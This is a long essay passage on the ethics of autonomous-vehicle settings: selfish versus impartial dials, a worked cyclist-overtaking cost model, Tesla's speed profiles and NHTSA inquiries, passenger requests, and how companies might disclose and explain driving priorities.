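Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that the state should prescribe one setting for every car. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they based this argument on comparing a free choice of settings to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

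In an invented example, Ana and Ben each own an AV and sometimes cross the road in front of the other's car. A selfish setting lowers its owner's risk of death by 1 unit and raises the other person's by 2, because a selfish car will sometimes kill several people to save one.

| Illustrative risk of death | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses impartial | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 5, Ben 2 |
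| Ana chooses selfish | Ana 2, Ben 5 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

Ana lowers her risk by choosing selfish whatever Ben does, from 3 to 2 if he chooses impartial and from 5 to 4 if he chooses selfish. Ben is in the same position, so both choose selfish and each ends up with a risk of 4 instead of 3. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning people to switch once they notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. The two therefore want the government to hold manufacturers to a standard with one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

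The argument assumes that selfish cars do more harm to others than good to their owners. If most crashes forced a choice between one life and another, Ana's choice would raise Ben's risk by only 1, and both would have a risk of 3 whether they both chose selfish settings or both chose impartial ones. Geisslinger's simulations give the argument's assumption some support. Compared with a planner that minimised total risk, the selfish planner caused 0.35 less harm to the AV's occupants and 0.99 more to everybody else, though the 0.35 difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

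The same simulations also cast doubt on the assumption that the victims of car owners' selfishness are other car owners. People in other vehicles suffered less harm with the selfish planner, and vulnerable road users bore the whole increase in harm.

A cyclist has no setting to choose. If Ben only cycles, Ana's selfish choice lowers her risk from 3 to 2 and raises his from 3 to 5, and he can't respond with a selfish choice of his own. Ana no longer has a selfish reason to want a mandatory rule, so the rule isn't in everyone's own interest. But the case for it is stronger, because Ben needs protection from a decision he has no part in.

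A mandatory rule could also put people off AVs, as the social dilemma surveys suggested. This is a reason to prefer a rule that limits the risk to each person over one that requires cars to sacrifice their passengers.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means. A pizza delivery driver has agreed to be used by the customer, but nobody has agreed to be run over so that a stranger's car can avoid hitting a truck. In his view, a mandatory setting has the same fault, because the state sacrifices people instead, and it also takes a moral decision away from the individual. The German ethics commission also worried about state paternalism.

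Bracanović also thinks people would live in fear of such cars. He compares them to a "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random so that doctors can kill them and use their organs to save others. The comparison seems unfair in one respect, because the lottery endangers people who were safe, while a rule that minimises harm reduces a danger that people in traffic already face.

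His own solution is to give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. That is reasonable for unavoidable crashes, but it helps little with the cyclist. Even in a car without an ethics setting, the designers have already divided the risk by setting how much room the car leaves and how heavily it weighs delay.

### A dial in the cyclist case

Suppose the car behind the cyclist has a continuous dial, *s*, and uses this formula:

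cost = *s* × passenger's risk + (1 − *s*) × others' risk + 0.1 × delay in seconds

Others' risk is the cyclist's and the oncoming driver's added together. With the illustrative figures from the first section, the costs are as follows.

| Setting *s* (illustrative) | Wait behind | Pass close | Pass wide | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.8 | 4.8 | Waits |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | Waits |
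| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Waits |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | Passes close |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | Passes close |

The car waits if *s* is below about 0.82, the value at which the passenger's risk counts 4.5 times as much as anyone else's. Above that value, it squeezes past the cyclist, so a private setting in someone else's car raises the cyclist's risk from 1 to 12 per million.

The passenger is no safer than when the car waits, so a setting that a company might sell as protection has only saved them 20 seconds. Contissa and colleagues would not defend this result, because they say the dial should make no difference when the passenger's life is not at stake. A planner that applies *s* to every trajectory would use it constantly, so engineers would have to restrict it to emergencies. But a planner has only higher and lower probabilities of harm, with no natural boundary between an emergency and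 ordinary driving.

A driving profile can shift risk in the same way without being labelled an ethical setting. If *s* stays at 0.5 and the weight on delay rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost is 5 for waiting, 4.4 for passing wide and 6.5 for passing close, so the car passes wide. With a weight above 1.25, it passes close. A "fast" profile that changes only the weight on delay can therefore harm the cyclist as much as an egoistic dial can.

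A limit of 10 per million on the risk to any one person prevents the close pass under either control. The dial then has no effect here, because the car waits at every setting. The fast profile can still make the car pass wide, which exposes the oncoming driver to a risk of 3 per million. The designers would have to decide whether that driver should bear this risk to save the car's user time.

### Tesla's speed profiles

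Tesla already offers a control of this kind in Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Drivers could once set their own maximum speed. Version 14, released in 2025, replaced that setting with five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Each profile affects the car's speed and how often it overtakes or changes lanes.

Tesla introduced its Mad Max driving profile in October 2025. In release notes quoted by SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another fast profile. On 24 October, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA added that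 the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately comment, according to Shepardson (2025), but it reposted a message recommending the mode to people who are "running late".

NHTSA had opened a broader investigation before Mad Max appeared. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) gives the opening date as 7 October. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and violations such as driving through red lights. Shepardson writes that the agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

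In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information as part of an assessment of how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but on 4 March NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

The evidence about how the cars behave varies in quality. The release note is good evidence that Tesla designed Mad Max to drive faster than Hurry. The claim that cars in Mad Max break speed limits comes from drivers on social media. There is stronger evidence than these posts for the system as a whole, because a Belgian road-safety group tested it around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that the cars exceeded the limit in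 most of the 30 km/h zones and attempted prohibited passes of cyclists. The test shows that the cyclist case arises on real roads.

Other reports of incidents combine measurements with personal accounts. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police in Colorado stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The police established the speed, but the claim that the car had been driving itself comes from the driver. TechRadar also relays a journalist's report that he got a ticket after his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in the Standard profile.

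After a fatal crash in Texas in June 2026, local authorities first said that Tesla's system was engaged. Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. To find out whether Tesla's Mad Max profile is more dangerous than Standard, investigators would need crash rates for each profile on similar roads, excluding crashes in which the driver had overridden the system.

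In August 2026, Tesla's Elluswamy more or less ruled out bringing back the maximum speed setting. He called it an "anti pattern", a term for a popular solution that causes more trouble than it prevents. He has a point, because a speed that suits a town is wrong on a motorway, and a driver who forgets to change it will hold up traffic. But the driver pays the fine if the car speeds. Some owners say they switch the system off to limit their speed, but a person legally responsible for a car's speed should be able to cap it with the system on. The profiles also tie speed to driving style, so a driver who wants to overtake slow trucks but never exceed the limit may have no suitable option.

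Robotaxi passengers have no pedals and can't be held responsible in the same way. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as supporting evidence and lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the company's choices are at fault, whatever the passenger wanted.

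### Spoken requests and inferred preferences

Passengers tell taxi drivers to hurry, slow down or stop at the next corner. A robotaxi company has to decide which of these requests its software should follow. According to *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026), earlier research systems commonly turned phrases such as "slow down" or "change lanes" directly into driving actions.

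That is risky when a passenger behind the cyclist says something like "go round him". A safer design would treat the request as information about what the passenger wants, and the planner would still choose among the trajectories that its limits allow. The planner could give more weight to delay and pass wide if the road is clear. If no allowed trajectory meets the request, the car should refuse and explain why.

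The car should grant requests for more caution more readily than requests for more speed, because extra caution rarely endangers anyone else. If one passenger wants to hurry and another feels frightened, the car should defer to the frightened one. A parent whose teenager rides alone might also want to lock the faster driving profiles.

A medical emergency is a harder case. Suppose each minute of delay adds 1 percentage point to a sick passenger's chance of dying. Passing wide saves 18 seconds, which reduces that chance by 3,000 per million, while adding a total risk of only 6 per million. Passing seems clearly right if the passenger is telling the truth. By the same arithmetic, the close pass would be even better, but it would save only 2 more seconds and put the cyclist above the limit of 10 per million.

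The car can't verify the emergency, though, and anyone late for a flight would have a reason to invent one. A remote operator could talk to the passenger, call an ambulance and approve a faster profile for that trip.

Luo and colleagues want the car to recognise what passengers need even when they don't say it. Their system, Intent2Drive, takes in a passenger's words along with cues such as emotions, posture, personal attributes and the situation. It uses these to estimate the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, travel preference and tolerance for risk, then selects an "aggressive", "standard" or "conservative" driving style. The style affects the route and the trajectory but not the planner's safety constraints.

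The researchers collected 1,120 descriptions of trips from 226 adults through questionnaires and interviews. For training, they added an equal number of artificial variants, in which a language model had changed a few details so that a different driving style would fit. On 240 real descriptions not used in training, the system chose the style that participants had confirmed in 85 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for the same language model without this training. When the system chose a driving style without first estimating urgency and the other states, it was right in 81 percent of cases.

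These are good results for reading descriptions, but a camera in a dark cabin may provide much worse information than a person describing their own mood. Even at the reported accuracy, a service with 1.5 million rides a month would choose the wrong style on more than 200,000 of them. Mistaking a relaxed passenger for a hurried one is also worse than the reverse, because people outside the car may be harmed.

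Using a passenger's tolerance for risk raises another problem that better accuracy would not solve. A passenger who enjoys fast driving can accept a risk to themselves, but their preference is no evidence of how much risk a cyclist accepts. The same problem applies to Tesla's plan, as 凤凰网 describes it, to train its cars to suit their occupants' preferences. Occupants can correct a car that seems too slow, but a cyclist it frightens has no way to send feedback.

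Inferred preferences seem suitable for choosing a gentler ride or a quieter route. The car should at least ask the passenger before driving faster based on an inferred preference, and it should follow the answer only within the limits that apply to a spoken request.

### Labels and defaults

A passenger who selects "fastest" may expect the car to overtake the cyclist. If the clearance rule and the solid line are both constraints, the car will wait 20 seconds in every profile. The label is misleading because the designers never intended to allow that maneuver, and the passenger may conclude that the car is broken. A label such as "More lane changes, same speed limits" would be less exciting but accurate.

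Labels can also influence which setting people choose. "Sloth" makes caution sound ridiculous, and "Mad Max" refers to films full of violent car chases. Few people would want to be seen choosing "egoist" on an ethics dial, but many might choose the same position if it were called "family protection". Designers should therefore test whether people choose differently when only the label changes.

A label is also misleading if its meaning changes. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla's driving profiles can behave quite differently after an update. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. These are users' reports, but a company could check them by driving the same test route in every profile before releasing each update. It could then tell users about any large difference.

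Defaults probably matter even more, because many people never open a settings menu. If a company offers five driving profiles and starts every ride in the second fastest, that profile is its main driving policy. In a shared vehicle, the setting should return to the default after each ride, so that a passenger who doesn't care about speed doesn't get the fast profile the last passenger chose.

### A test for each control

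Before adding a control, designers can ask who would bear the added risk, whether every setting is legal, whether the user can reverse the choice in time, and what happens if nobody adjusts it.

| Control | Who bears the added risk | Within the law | Reversible | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler acceleration and cornering | Almost nobody, if emergency braking is unchanged | Yes | At any time | Moderate |
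| Lower maximum speed | Mainly impatient drivers who overtake, and people they meet | Yes, unless the car obstructs traffic | At any time | Off |
| Faster profile within a safety limit | Passengers and people outside | Only if every profile obeys traffic law | Between manoeuvres | Off, with a reset after each ride |
| Faster driving because of inferred urgency | The same people | Under the same condition | Only if the passenger notices | Off until the passenger confirms |
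| More weight on passengers' safety | People outside | Doubtful, especially at the extreme | The setting is, an injury isn't | Equal weights |
| More weight on other people's safety | Everyone in the car | Probably, for a consenting adult | The setting is, an injury isn't | Equal weights |

Settings for gentler driving and a lower maximum speed pass easily, and there is a good case for offering both in every AV. A faster profile can pass if the company publishes the limit and tests each profile against it. The limit must also protect the oncoming driver, who gains nothing from the passenger's faster trip. Where the EU recommendations apply, a car using the faster profile could not cross a solid line merely to save time.

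Users should not be allowed to give passengers' safety extra weight, because the people who would bear the risk have no say in the setting. Letting users put other people's safety ahead of their own is easier to justify, but only for an adult travelling alone. If a child is also in the car, it should return to equal weights.

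## What users should be told about the vehicle's priorities

Many passengers will never have a control that affects how the car treats cyclists. The company has made that choice, and passengers can only decide whether to get in. To decide sensibly, they need a policy disclosure, which tells them before they ride what the company has designed the vehicle to prioritise. An explanation comes later and describes one action, such as "waiting for a cyclist".

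### Two workshops

*1st Workshop on Ethically Inspired User Interfaces for Automated Driving*, by Riener, Jeon and colleagues, sets out the plan for a meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in October 2016. The death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had made headlines that July. The organisers asked how to reach ethically sound decisions and turn them into algorithms, how to display the factors behind those decisions inside the vehicle, and whether humans or machines should decide when lives are at stake. For the display, they asked whether there could be a "speedometer" for ethics.

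A speedometer works because speed is a single quantity with a familiar unit. A similar gauge for altruism would hide most of what the planner considers. In the cyclist case, the planner weighs risks to three people against a delay, and the gauge, like the single angle of altruism discussed earlier, would not show how much weight the delay gets.

Riener and colleagues doubted that a driver could use ethical information in the seconds before a crash, and thought that a car recommending whom to kill would come close to making the decision itself. Both concerns are good reasons to inform people before the trip. The organisers also noted that many drivers did not know that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, could fail in stop-and-go traffic or on sharp bends. People therefore need to know what a system cannot do as well as what it prioritises.

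Two of the 2016 organisers, Andreas Riener and Ignacio Alvarez, helped to run a successor in Brisbane in September 2025. In *1st Workshop on Exploring the Potential of XAI and HMI*, Karur, Riener and colleagues (2025) asked a different question, whether explainable AI (XAI) and human-machine interfaces (HMI) could reduce moral, legal and social disputes over automated driving. XAI is a set of methods for making a system's decisions understandable.

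By then, other researchers had also turned to ordinary driving. In *A Workshop on Driving Style of Automated Vehicles in Ambiguous Driving Scenarios*, Lee, Sahin and colleagues asked whether an AV should overtake a slow vehicle or keep following it. Mirnig (2022), another of the 2016 organisers, argued in a keynote that dilemmas are the wrong place to start when designing a vehicle's decisions. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) consider routine decisions, such as overtaking cyclists, to be underexplored.

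A good interface can settle some of these conflicts, for instance by showing an impatient passenger why the car is designed to wait. It helps much less with conflicts between the passenger and the cyclist, who cannot see the screen.

### Who needs to know what

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, think it unwise to let users discover a machine's ethics by trial and error, but warn that a laborious introduction may be unworkable. How much users should be told depends on what they have to decide.

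| Person | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The main priorities, the available settings, and what the company may change later | Before paying |
| Owner | Any change to those priorities, and the owner's legal duties | Before an update takes effect |
| Supervising driver | How the system treats other road users, and when to take over | Before the first drive and after each relevant update |
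| Robotaxi passenger | The rules most likely to affect the ride, and how to stop the car or get help | When opening an account, with a short reminder in the car |

The supervising driver needs this information most urgently, because they have to be ready to step in if the system might pass a cyclist too closely. An owner who never drives may still have legal duties, and Charisi and colleagues say that whoever is legally responsible for a fully autonomous car should know its ethics settings. When a parent accepts the terms for a teenager who rides alone, both should get this information.

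The cyclist needs some of the same information but will never open the company's app, so the company should publish the disclosure where anyone can read it.

### Why disclose priorities

Passengers cannot meaningfully accept a risk that they don't know about. In the illustrative figures, passing the cyclist wide raises the passenger's risk from 1 to 3 per million and saves 18 seconds. Some passengers would gladly accept this, and others would rather wait. Disclosure lets those who would rather wait choose another service, though this helps little if every company has the same policy or there is no other way to get home. Telling passengers also doesn't mean that the cyclist has consented.

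Disclosure also makes the car more predictable. In *Law and order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) point out that people commonly commit minor traffic violations and partly accept them, whereas AVs will have to follow the law strictly. They surveyed people in Germany about the conflicts that arise when a user wants something the vehicle is not allowed to do. A passenger who knows that the car usually waits at a solid line is less likely to think it has broken down. In a car with driver assistance, the same knowledge might stop an annoyed driver from pressing the accelerator.

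People who supervise or maintain a vehicle need to know its priorities to meet their responsibilities, but a company could use disclosure to shift blame onto users. A passenger who has read that the car may cross a solid line did not choose that policy and cannot change it, so having read the notice should not make the passenger responsible if a crash follows.

Charisi and colleagues give two reasons for informing society as a whole. The first is that citizens can then judge which systems they want and lobby their representatives. The second is that a society that has confidence in a class of machines should accept some collective responsibility for their ethics. This second reason holds only if the public had a real chance to object. A cyclists' association, for example, cannot object to how much weight a vehicle gives to avoiding delay if no company has published that information. Germany's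 ethics commission wanted the public to learn how companies program their vehicles.

### Objections to detail

Few robotaxi passengers will read several pages before a ten-minute ride. If they have to tap "agree" on every trip, they will soon do it without looking. These are problems with the length and timing of the disclosure, and a company can address them by showing everyone one sentence with links to longer versions.

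Accurate figures may also frighten people away from a car that is safer than their own driving. If overtaking raises a passenger's risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, a company could truthfully say that it triples the risk or that it adds 2 in a million, but the first sounds much worse. Companies should give the absolute risk and compare it with a familiar alternative, such as waiting or a careful human driver. If passengers still object after a fair comparison, the company has evidence that they object to the policy itself and not just to how the risk was presented.

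Company lawyers may worry that a precise promise will be used in court. If the company discloses a passing distance of 1.5 m and the car injures a cyclist while passing at 1.2 m, the cyclist can use the disclosure as evidence. This exposes the company to liability, but it also gives the company a reason to check that the car does what it promised. Trade secrets are a better reason to hold back some details. Charisi and colleagues expect manufacturers to regard the process behind an ethical decision as their property, even when lawyers and expert witnesses need to understand it. Manufacturers can give such details to a regulator in confidence and tell the public the limits and priorities.

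Other road users might exploit what they learn. Charisi and colleagues imagine children discovering that driverless cars slow down near them, then making a game of it. The delays annoy passengers and might eventually lead somebody to disable the safeguards. But these children learn the policy by watching the cars, so secrecy would not help for long. A cyclist who learns that the car leaves her 1.5 m might ride further from the kerb to hold it back, but she might do that for her own safety anyway. Companies do have good reason to withhold details that would help someone deceive the sensors or break into the software.

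The last two objections identify opposite risks: a disclosure can be falsely precise or too simple. A figure such as 3 per million looks more certain than the estimates behind it. But according to Charisi and colleagues, any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system will be a partly inaccurate simplification or "a complete lie". Their warning applies best to explanations of why a neural network chose a particular action. A company can more easily describe a firm limit, such as 1.5 m of clearance enforced by a separate check, accurately in a few words. Where it has only estimates, it should give a range.

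### The Mercedes remark

In October 2016, *Car and Driver* published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. He said that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car." He reasoned that the consequences of sacrificing the car are hard to predict, so the people it was meant to save might be hurt anyway. He also said that nearly all the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

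Many headlines turned this into a plan for Mercedes cars to prioritise occupants over pedestrians. Daimler, then the parent company, responded that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany.

Von Hugo's remark was about certainty, but the public read it as a ranking of lives. That reading had some basis. A car can usually predict the fate of its belted passenger better than that of a pedestrian or the drivers behind. A rule to save whoever is most certain to survive would therefore often favour the passenger, even if nobody had decided that passengers matter more.

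Daimler's correction clarified the principle but not how the car would behave. A reader still could not tell how close to a cyclist the car would drive, or how much risk it would put on its passenger to give the cyclist more room. "The highest possible safety for everyone" has the same weakness, because it does not settle any case in which making one person safer makes another less safe. A company would do better to describe a few common situations, say what the car does in each, and list the situations the statement does not cover. It should also publish a single approved text, so that nobody has to piece the policy together from an executive's interview.

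### What experiments show

The evidence on how disclosure affects people is thin. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same car to everyone, tell only some participants its priorities, and compare the two groups' answers.

The closest evidence on purchases comes from the social dilemma surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. The median likelihood of buying was 31 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for a car that minimised casualties than for one that protected its passengers. This large difference mainly measures dislike of a policy, and does not show how people would have rated the same car without being told its policy.

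Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, found that drivers who could verify the information a system gave them felt less conflict with the vehicle, trusted it more and rejected an overtaking manoeuvre less often. This suggests that drivers may trust a statement they can check, such as a clearance in metres, more than "we put safety first", but the experiment did not test a statement of ethical priorities. Fewer rejections are good only if the manoeuvre is safe, because a supervising driver who trusts the vehicle too much may fail to intervene.

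It is unclear whether disclosure changes how people assign blame after a crash. People might blame a company less for following a policy it had announced, or more because it had put the trade-off in writing. There is also little basis for predicting how many people would refuse a ride because of the disclosure.

A useful experiment could randomly assign people to see no disclosure, one sentence or a full screen about the cyclist, then ask whether they would take the ride. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent between two groups in the share who would. They should also ask people to answer as cyclists, who may react quite differently to the same text.

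### What IEEE 7001 asks for

IEEE, an international engineering organisation, published IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard for transparency in autonomous systems, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency for each stakeholder group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Users, for example, need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.

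*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft that preceded the final standard. It defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the recipient. The table gives the paper's shortened version of the levels for users of robots, which include AVs. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the cyclist.

| Level in the draft | What the company provides | Cyclist example |
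|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The passenger finds out on the road |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A page about overtaking |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of that information | The user places a cyclist on a road and watches the car |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The passenger asks why the car has not overtaken |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The passenger asks about a slow cyclist before leaving |
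| 5 | Not defined | – |

Levels 1, 2 and 4 can be used to disclose the car's policy, while level 3 concerns an action the car has already taken. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a company could offer the simulation and leave out the manual. Winfield and colleagues said in 2021 that levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers much easier to produce, but a fluent answer may not match what the planner would do.

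Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group of stakeholders. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant", and want companies to give the level for each group. They also see value in explaining why a product does not need a higher level. In their example, an invented maker of hospital vacuum cleaners provides a manual and an interactive guide, but omits the question functions because the robot has few behaviours. A robotaxi company would find it harder to justify that omission because its vehicles have more behaviours.

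The draft levels have an important gap in how they handle value trade-offs. Read strictly, the definition of transparency covers the weight the car gives to delay, because that weight is one cause of its decision to wait or pass. But the levels for users mainly describe the format of the information. A company could reach level 1 with a manual that described waiting behind cyclists but omitted how long a delay must be to change the car's behaviour.

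The draft requires even less information for the public. At its first level for bystanders, the system must identify itself and be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. The next levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. The cyclist would learn that the car behind her has no driver, but not how much room it will leave her.

Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. A higher level of transparency may therefore increase trust without making that trust more accurate, and companies need to measure both the level of trust and its accuracy.

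### A demonstration people can try

In *Encoding Social & Ethical Values in Autonomous Navigation*, Tang, Moffat and colleagues describe an interactive online simulation from 2024 in which visitors play the roles of developers, passengers and members of the public. An AV crosses a city drawn as a 15-by-15 grid, with a fire station and a school in the way. Each square has a weight, and the software looks for the route with the lowest total of distance and weights.

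The researchers assumed that parents and pupils wanted AVs to avoid the school from 6 to 8 am and from 5 to 7 pm. Visitors can change the start, the destination and the time of day, then see how the weights and the route change. The demonstration has four parts:

- **Rule:** During those hours, the software raises the weight of every square within two squares of the school from 1 to 10.
- **Risk:** It adds an energy cost of 1 to a safety risk of 9 near the school, which also gives 10.
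- **Language model:** GPT-4 reads a news alert about a fire, raises the weights of nine squares around it and writes a short explanation.
- **Chat:** A passenger asks for changes in ordinary language. The assistant agrees to avoid a road beside the fire station, but refuses to drive through the fire area, even when the passenger insists.

The rule and the risk calculation produce the same route, so a visitor who saw only the map could not tell which one was in use. If the software used live data, the measured risk would fall on a school holiday and a car using the risk calculation might drive past the school, while a car following the rule would still go round it. A disclosure should therefore include the reason for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on it.

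The numbers also show how strong a weight of 10 is. Counting distance, a straight move into an ordinary square adds 2 to a route's penalty, and a move into one near the school adds 11. Crossing five school squares therefore adds 45 more than crossing five ordinary ones, enough to justify a detour of 22 squares on a map only 15 squares wide. Visitors who can see this weight may realise that "prefers to avoid the school" means something close to "avoids it whenever there is another way".

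Tang and colleagues did not report whether visitors understood AVs better after the demonstration. It is much simpler than a real planner, and it chooses routes rather than how to pass someone. The chat assistant is the least reliable part to copy for disclosure. Tang and colleagues warn that even the best language models make mistakes and that malicious users can manipulate them, so they also want fixed software checks on the route. A company could use the same format for the cyclist, with sliders for the expected delay and the cyclist's speed, as long as the simulation ran the car's own planner.

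### Three versions for the cyclist

In Britain, where the exception for slow cyclists applies, the car from the earlier example with a 20-point penalty for crossing the solid line would never overtake with less than 1.5 m of clearance. It would pass wide only if it expected a delay of more than 28 seconds.

The shortest disclosure could appear when a passenger books a ride:

> This car does not overtake cyclists with less than 1.5 metres of space, even if your trip takes longer.

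If the car expects a delay of 20 seconds, it waits behind a cyclist even when it could pass at once with 1.5 metres of space. It would therefore be wrong to tell users "This car waits until it can pass cyclists with 1.5 metres of space", although that sounds more natural. The shorter sentence is accurate but leaves out the solid line, the oncoming driver and the added risk to the passenger from overtaking.

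One screen in the app has room for these:

> **Overtaking cyclists**
>
> The car leaves at least 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist. No setting or request changes this. Where the centre line is solid, the car usually waits. It may cross the line if the law allows, the road ahead is clear and the expected wait is about half a minute or more. Overtaking this way is slightly riskier for you, the cyclist and oncoming drivers than waiting. If you feel unsafe or have a medical emergency, press Help.

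This text takes about 20 seconds to read, the same length as the delay in the original example, so the company should show it when someone opens an account and when the policy changes. It omits the size of the risks, the meaning of "clear" and the price the company has put on time.

The technical annex is for regulators, researchers, journalists and curious passengers.

| Item | Illustrative value |
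|---|---|
| Minimum clearance | 1.5 m, as a constraint |
| Maximum risk to any one person | 10 per million manoeuvres |
| Score | Total risk per million + seconds of delay + 20 for crossing a solid line |
| Risk when waiting | Passenger 1, cyclist 1, oncoming driver 0 |
| Risk when passing wide | Passenger 3, cyclist 2, oncoming driver 3 |
| Expected delay above which the car passes | 28 seconds |
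| Effect of error in the estimates | 36 seconds if passing wide is twice as risky as estimated |
| Clear road required | 160 m, if oncoming traffic travels at up to 60 mph |
| Price of time | The greatest harm counts as much as 1 million seconds, or about 12 days |
| Approval | Name, date, software version and reasons |

An outside engineer could find a fault here that is not visible in the shorter versions. Suppose impatient drivers behind the AV start to overtake on blind bends, and the total risk of waiting rises from 2 to 9 per million, slightly above the risk of passing wide, which is 8. With an expected delay of 20 seconds, waiting scores 29 and passing scores 30, so the car waits. The penalty that the designers added out of respect for the line keeps the car in the more dangerous position.

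Even the annex does not cover how often the sensors miss a cyclist or how the company obtained its risk estimates. Those would need separate reports. If the planner is a neural network, there may be no such formula to publish, but the company could report the delay at which the car started to pass in simulations and the range of situations it tested.

### Checking that readers understood

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, observe that existing ways of explaining AV decisions mainly help researchers and engineers to debug and monitor their systems. A disclosure that seems clear to its authors may not answer a passenger's questions, so companies should test it on people who might actually ride. Asking "Was this clear?" is not enough, because people can feel sure about a wrong interpretation. It is better to ask readers of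 the one-screen version to predict what the car will do:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The line is solid, the road is clear and the car expects to wait 10 seconds. What will it do? | Wait |
| You are late and ask it to squeeze past. Will it? | No |
| Is overtaking across the line as safe for you as waiting? | No |
| If a crash is unavoidable, will the car protect you or a pedestrian? | The screen doesn't say |

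The last question matters because, in the Mercedes episode, people took a remark about certainty as a general ranking of lives. Readers who answer "me" have inferred a promise that the company never made. If many readers give that answer, the company should add a sentence about what the disclosure does not cover.

Some people will guess correctly, so a second group should answer the questions without reading the screen. If 80 of 100 readers get an answer right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a badly confusing sentence but too large to compare two good ones. Supervising drivers should take the test again a few weeks later, since they have to remember the policy while driving.

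To check the annex, an engineer from outside the company can use it to predict the car's choice at expected delays of 10, 27, 29 and 60 seconds, then run the same cases in the company's simulator. The car should wait at 10 and 27 seconds and pass at 29 and 60. If it doesn't, either the annex is incomplete or the car does not follow the published policy.

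## Explaining the vehicle's choices during and after a ride

Even a passenger who has read the company's policy may wonder why the car is moving slowly behind a cyclist. An explanation during the ride can answer that question. Designers have to decide when the car should give an explanation, what it should contain, how detailed it should be and which channel should carry it. They also have to make sure that the reason given is the real one.

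### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

An early experiment on these questions tested driver assistance. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group how the car would act ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

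Students who heard only the car's action ("Car is braking") drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best, running over it 1.06 times, but they also felt most negative about the drive. Students preferred hearing the reason alone, and messages with a reason made them accept the system more.

Koo and colleagues, whose work Nissan supported, suggest that "Car is braking" led students to leave all the driving to the car, including the steering. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Of six measures of safe driving, only the steering measure differed significantly. Even if the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would differ significantly about a quarter of the time. The explanation also doesn't apply to robotaxi passengers, who don't steer. More generally, people may not drive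 best with the message they like most.

### When to speak

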